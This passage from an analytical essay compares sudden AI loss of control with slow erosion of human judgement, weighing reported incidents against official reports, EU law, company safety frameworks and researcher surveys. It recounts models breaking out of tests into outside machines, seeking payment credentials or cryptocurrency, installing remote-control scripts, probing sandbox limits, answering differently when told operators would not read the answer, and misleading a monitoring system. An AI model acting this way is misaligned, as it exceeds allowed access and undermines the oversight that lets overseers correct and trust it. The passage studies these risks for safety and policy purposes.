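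No Claude model showed any sign of seeking power for its own sake. Mythos 5 did look for money, because it needed a phone number to register an account. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but when it found a free way to register, it used that instead. This is a small example of the claim that resources help with almost any goal. It also fits Bales's guess that AI systems may seek power only as far as a task requires. With a much larger task, the same behaviour could lead a model to seek much more.

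The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abort its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it an acceptable way to quit after its target shut down, the model quit every time within four turns. An AI system trying to gain power would have had little reason to accept that offer.

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions. However, when researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they told it the answer was a private note that its operators wouldn't read. The difference is modest and doesn't prove deliberate deception, but it is slightly worrying that the model's answers depended on who it was told would read them. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also found hints of unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers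 these inconclusive.

None of the models achieved a lasting escape. Anthropic reported in July that no Claude model had copied itself out of the company's systems in the three incidents known at the time. The research model did install a script for remotely controlling the machine it had entered, and the early Opus 4.6 changed its target's settings to make access easier. Both steps strengthened the models' access to those machines, but neither let the models run where Anthropic couldn't switch them off.

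The four break-ins relied on weaknesses in computer systems, with no evident use of persuasion. The risks from persuasive AI and from AI that hacks may therefore develop separately, and persuasion trials would have given no warning of these incidents. The closest thing to persuasion was the effect of Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning on one of Anthropic's AI monitoring systems. Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed the incident because this reasoning misled it as well as the model.

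### A configuration error or an early warning

The more reassuring interpretation is that people made ordinary security mistakes and have since fixed them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that none of the hacks would have happened without prompting, which is fair for the Claude incidents because Anthropic had told the models to attack something.

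On a more worrying reading, the mistakes gave the models an opportunity, and the models' own dispositions led them to use it. OpenAI's agents had instructions to solve hacking tasks, but not to attack Hugging Face. Mythos 5 misbehaved in the British test without an accidental connection, and it tried to cross its sandbox's limits during ordinary programming work. On this reading, a more capable model with the same recklessness could do irreversible harm even if it did not seek power.

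Both readings are partly right, since bad configuration explains how the Claude models reached the internet and misalignment helps to explain what they did there. People could reverse these failures of control, which look more like accidents by overeager agents than like the hidden rebellion in *AI 2027*. The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can cross limits unnoticed, but weak evidence that such systems will develop secret aims.

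Future incidents could show which reading deserves more weight. If better isolation is enough, break-ins should become rare even as models become more capable. OpenAI's September incident is some evidence against this, because it happened a month after the company began tightening its controls. However, that incident also began with a configuration error.

Researchers could also watch what a model does after it has finished its task. A model that is reckless but only trying to complete its task should stop once it has the flag or is told it may give up. Keeping stolen credentials, copying itself elsewhere or resisting a clear order to stop would be much stronger evidence of a developing takeover. So would behaving very differently when it didn't expect people to be watching.

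Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Independent review matters because Anthropic has already revised its assessment once and used Claude models to search the transcripts and grade much of the evidence.

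## How official reports, rules and forecasts weigh the two pathways

Governments and companies have had to prioritise AI risks without waiting for such reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It appeared in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so it covers neither the contests with champion debaters nor the break-ins, which had not yet come to light.

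### One report, three categories

The report classifies manipulation as a malicious use of AI, loss of control as a malfunction, and loss of autonomy as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from widespread use of AI. It doesn't rank the two pathways by likelihood.

| Risk | Category | Some of the evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Malicious use | In half an hour, an AI trying to cause mistakes raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points (108 people) | Real cases exist, but little sign that they are widespread or unusually effective |
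| Loss of control | Malfunction | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of it | Current systems lack the necessary abilities |
| Loss of autonomy | Systemic risk | People corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort (2,784 people) | Early signs of weaker critical thinking, with long-term effects unknown |

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and where people will deploy them. The break-ins count against the argument about monitoring, since Anthropic didn't notice its own cases for weeks or months.

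The three categories make it hard to see slow erosion as a whole. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the most severe forms of the active kind. The chapter on autonomy covers part of the passive kind, but it is mostly about individuals' skills, AI companions and mental health.

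As a result, the report assesses sudden loss of control by its worst possible outcomes and slow erosion mainly by its present symptoms. A reader could easily conclude that sudden loss of control is grave but hypothetical, and that slow erosion is real but mild. That contrast comes partly from the evidence and partly from how the report divides the subject.

One short passage covers how small losses of autonomy might add up. If people's decision-making skills decline, they may become worse at overseeing AI systems in critical sectors, and disruptions to individuals could build up until they affect society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative", which is fair because nobody has measured such a build-up. But weaker oversight would also make a sudden loss of control more likely, so it should be discussed outside the chapter on autonomy too.

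The report's judgements about sudden loss of control have become outdated faster than those about slow erosion. It said that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was fully autonomous from start to finish, and that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. In January, the month before the report came out, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already taken control of an outside machine, but nobody had noticed. Bengio and colleagues also identified a lack of long-term studies on autonomy, and that gap remains largely unfilled.

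### The UN panel before and after the break-ins became public

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report in July. The report groups the risks differently, listing sycophancy alongside deception and loss of control as failures of alignment. This grouping seems better for comparing the pathways, since a chatbot that flatters a lonely man and an agent that breaks out of a test may both have learned unwanted behaviour because training rewarded it.

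The panel also warns of two harms to society as a whole. "Epistemic erosion" is a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood, and the "liar's dividend" lets a dishonest politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Persuasion trials hardly measure these mechanisms of slow erosion, because a person can lose trust in all evidence without being persuaded on any particular issue.

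The panel's evidence for them is thinner than its language suggests. At one point it refers to documented cases of AI-generated deepfakes heavily influencing elections. But in its own case study, on the annulment of Romania's presidential election over digital interference, it says that the finding is still in legal dispute and that experts disagree about the role of AI in such cases. The panel also acknowledges that existing studies offer snapshots, "not the cumulative trajectory", and that how individual conversations lead to effects on society is poorly understood.

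On loss of control, the panel concludes that current oversight cannot adequately handle systems that hide their aims or recognise tests. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a reason for caution, but science can't rule out slow erosion either, and the statement isn't an estimate of how likely catastrophic harm is.

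Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. The objection matters for both pathways because OpenAI's staff chose the training reward behind the flattering GPT-4o update, and Anthropic's staff chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. Salvaggio does credit the panel for one sentence naming design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

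In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single topic, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He and his colleagues had set out three similar conditions in February, when they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

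Part of the change comes from how the two documents define loss of control. The February report counts only cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The brief counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident in which OpenAI's model kept running for two and a half hours after an alert would arguably meet the brief's definition but clearly not the report's. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

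The panel writes these briefs in response to new developments, which favours risks that produce incidents with a date, a victim and a culprit, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Slow erosion might never produce an event that prompts a brief, even if it were doing more harm. Research priorities show a similar imbalance. Loss of control is one of five headings in the risk assessment chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). No heading names manipulation or autonomy, though one on downstream impacts could cover them.

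### What European law would catch

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

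Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to make a pensioner move her savings into a worthless fund. This case involves a deceptive technique, a decision and a loss that a court can measure. Now suppose an assistant leaves ten million users slightly less inclined to check what they read. No user can point to a bad decision or a significant harm, and the assistant may not have used a manipulative technique, since the users asked for its advice and welcomed it.

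The law makes some allowance for such effects. It covers harm to groups as well as to individuals, and its preamble mentions harms that build up over time when it discusses the exploitation of vulnerable people. A regulator could therefore argue that many small effects add up to a significant one, but this would be hard to prove. If opinion on a question is evenly split, a simple trial needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point. Almost no one could run a trial that large except the company that runs the assistant, which could do it easily.

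Without the requirement of significant harm, the ban could cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. It would make more sense to keep the high threshold for punishing companies but require them to look for smaller effects.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025) explains that developers must also develop scenarios for how each risk they identify could happen in the real world. A developer that follows the Code must therefore examine both manipulation and loss of control before dismissing either.

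The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers both an assistant that gives slanted answers to a whole electorate and an AI system that manipulates the few engineers able to switch it off.

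It doesn't obviously cover people who willingly stop deciding for themselves, as in Krook's scenario, because nobody is distorting anything. Developers are also supposed to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company could add dependence to its list. But the company would have to think of that risk on its own, whereas it is required to consider the four named risks.

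The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It is too soon to know whether the assessments of manipulation will have much effect.

### Why Google DeepMind tracks manipulation and OpenAI stopped

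Companies also write their own frameworks. In these frameworks, they set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made opposite decisions about persuasion that year.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The second version, from April 2025, dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

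The new version also set criteria for the risks it tracks, which help explain the decision. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow erosion is not instantaneous, and nobody can yet show that it is irremediable, so these criteria would exclude it even if it eventually did enormous harm.

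Sudden loss of control doesn't match any one of OpenAI's categories either. The second version of its framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It lists a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards among areas for further research. The controls OpenAI described in November 2026 show that it has since changed how it contains its models because of that year's incidents.

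Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold applies to a model that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

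Both companies therefore reserve their frameworks for severe harm, but they disagree about whether persuasion could cause it. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable for mass opinion, given the results of the persuasion trials and the midterms. But DeepMind's position is stronger when it comes to high-stakes decisions, because persuading even a few people could do great damage.

Neither framework is aimed at slow erosion. DeepMind's threshold concerns a person who misuses a model, so it leaves out assistants that weaken their users' judgement without anyone intending it. OpenAI has come closer to addressing slow erosion outside its framework, saying in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It has also signed the EU's Code, so it is still committed to assessing manipulation under the Code.

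Outsiders have little power to correct a company that chooses the wrong risks to track. The UN panel notes that developers set these thresholds themselves, with no standard way of testing against them and no external verification. A company that stops tracking a risk will also produce less evidence that might show it was wrong to stop.

### Few forecasts separate the pathways

Hardly any forecasts give separate probabilities for slow erosion and sudden loss of control. The forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover what AI systems will be able to do, not how people might lose control. The closest attempts are personal guesses, such as those a commenter gave in the LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment. But the commenter's figure for slow erosion also includes extreme concentration of power, which could happen abruptly if a small group seized power.

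The best-known survey of researchers shows why a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others a narrower question, how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause this outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

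Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random and large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the doubling. The wording seems to have made a big difference, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. If changing a few words can double the estimate, the survey is too imprecise to show which pathway is more likely.

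Neither question separates the two pathways. "Disempowerment" could mean that an AI system seized power or that people gradually gave it up, and "inability to control" could describe a machine that nobody can switch off or an economy that people are afraid to shut down. In the same survey, 79% of researchers thought AI manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. This doesn't give a probability either, because people can be very concerned about something they consider fairly unlikely.

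Overall estimates also don't show how the two pathways are connected. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of severe slow erosion at 20%, and the chance of a takeover at 30% if that erosion happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall chance of a takeover is then 10% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05), and six of those ten percentage points come from futures in which people had already lost much of their judgement or influence. Her estimate of the chance that at least one of the two outcomes happens is 24%.

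Suppose a forecaster thinks that the erosion of people's judgement makes an AI takeover more likely. If a survey asks her only about "AI catastrophe", she might answer 10% or 24%, depending on whether she counts a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything. Another forecaster could give the same answer while believing that erosion and takeover are unrelated. The two would disagree about whether protecting people's judgement helps prevent a takeover, but readers couldn't tell that from their headline numbers.

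A better survey would ask the same people about each pathway separately, then about how much one would raise the chance of the other. It would also need to ask about outcomes that someone could check. For sudden loss of control, it could ask whether an AI system will run for 30 days on computers that its developer cannot access or shut down. For slow erosion, it could ask how much worse people will be at making personal decisions without AI after years of using it, but there is no agreed test for this yet.
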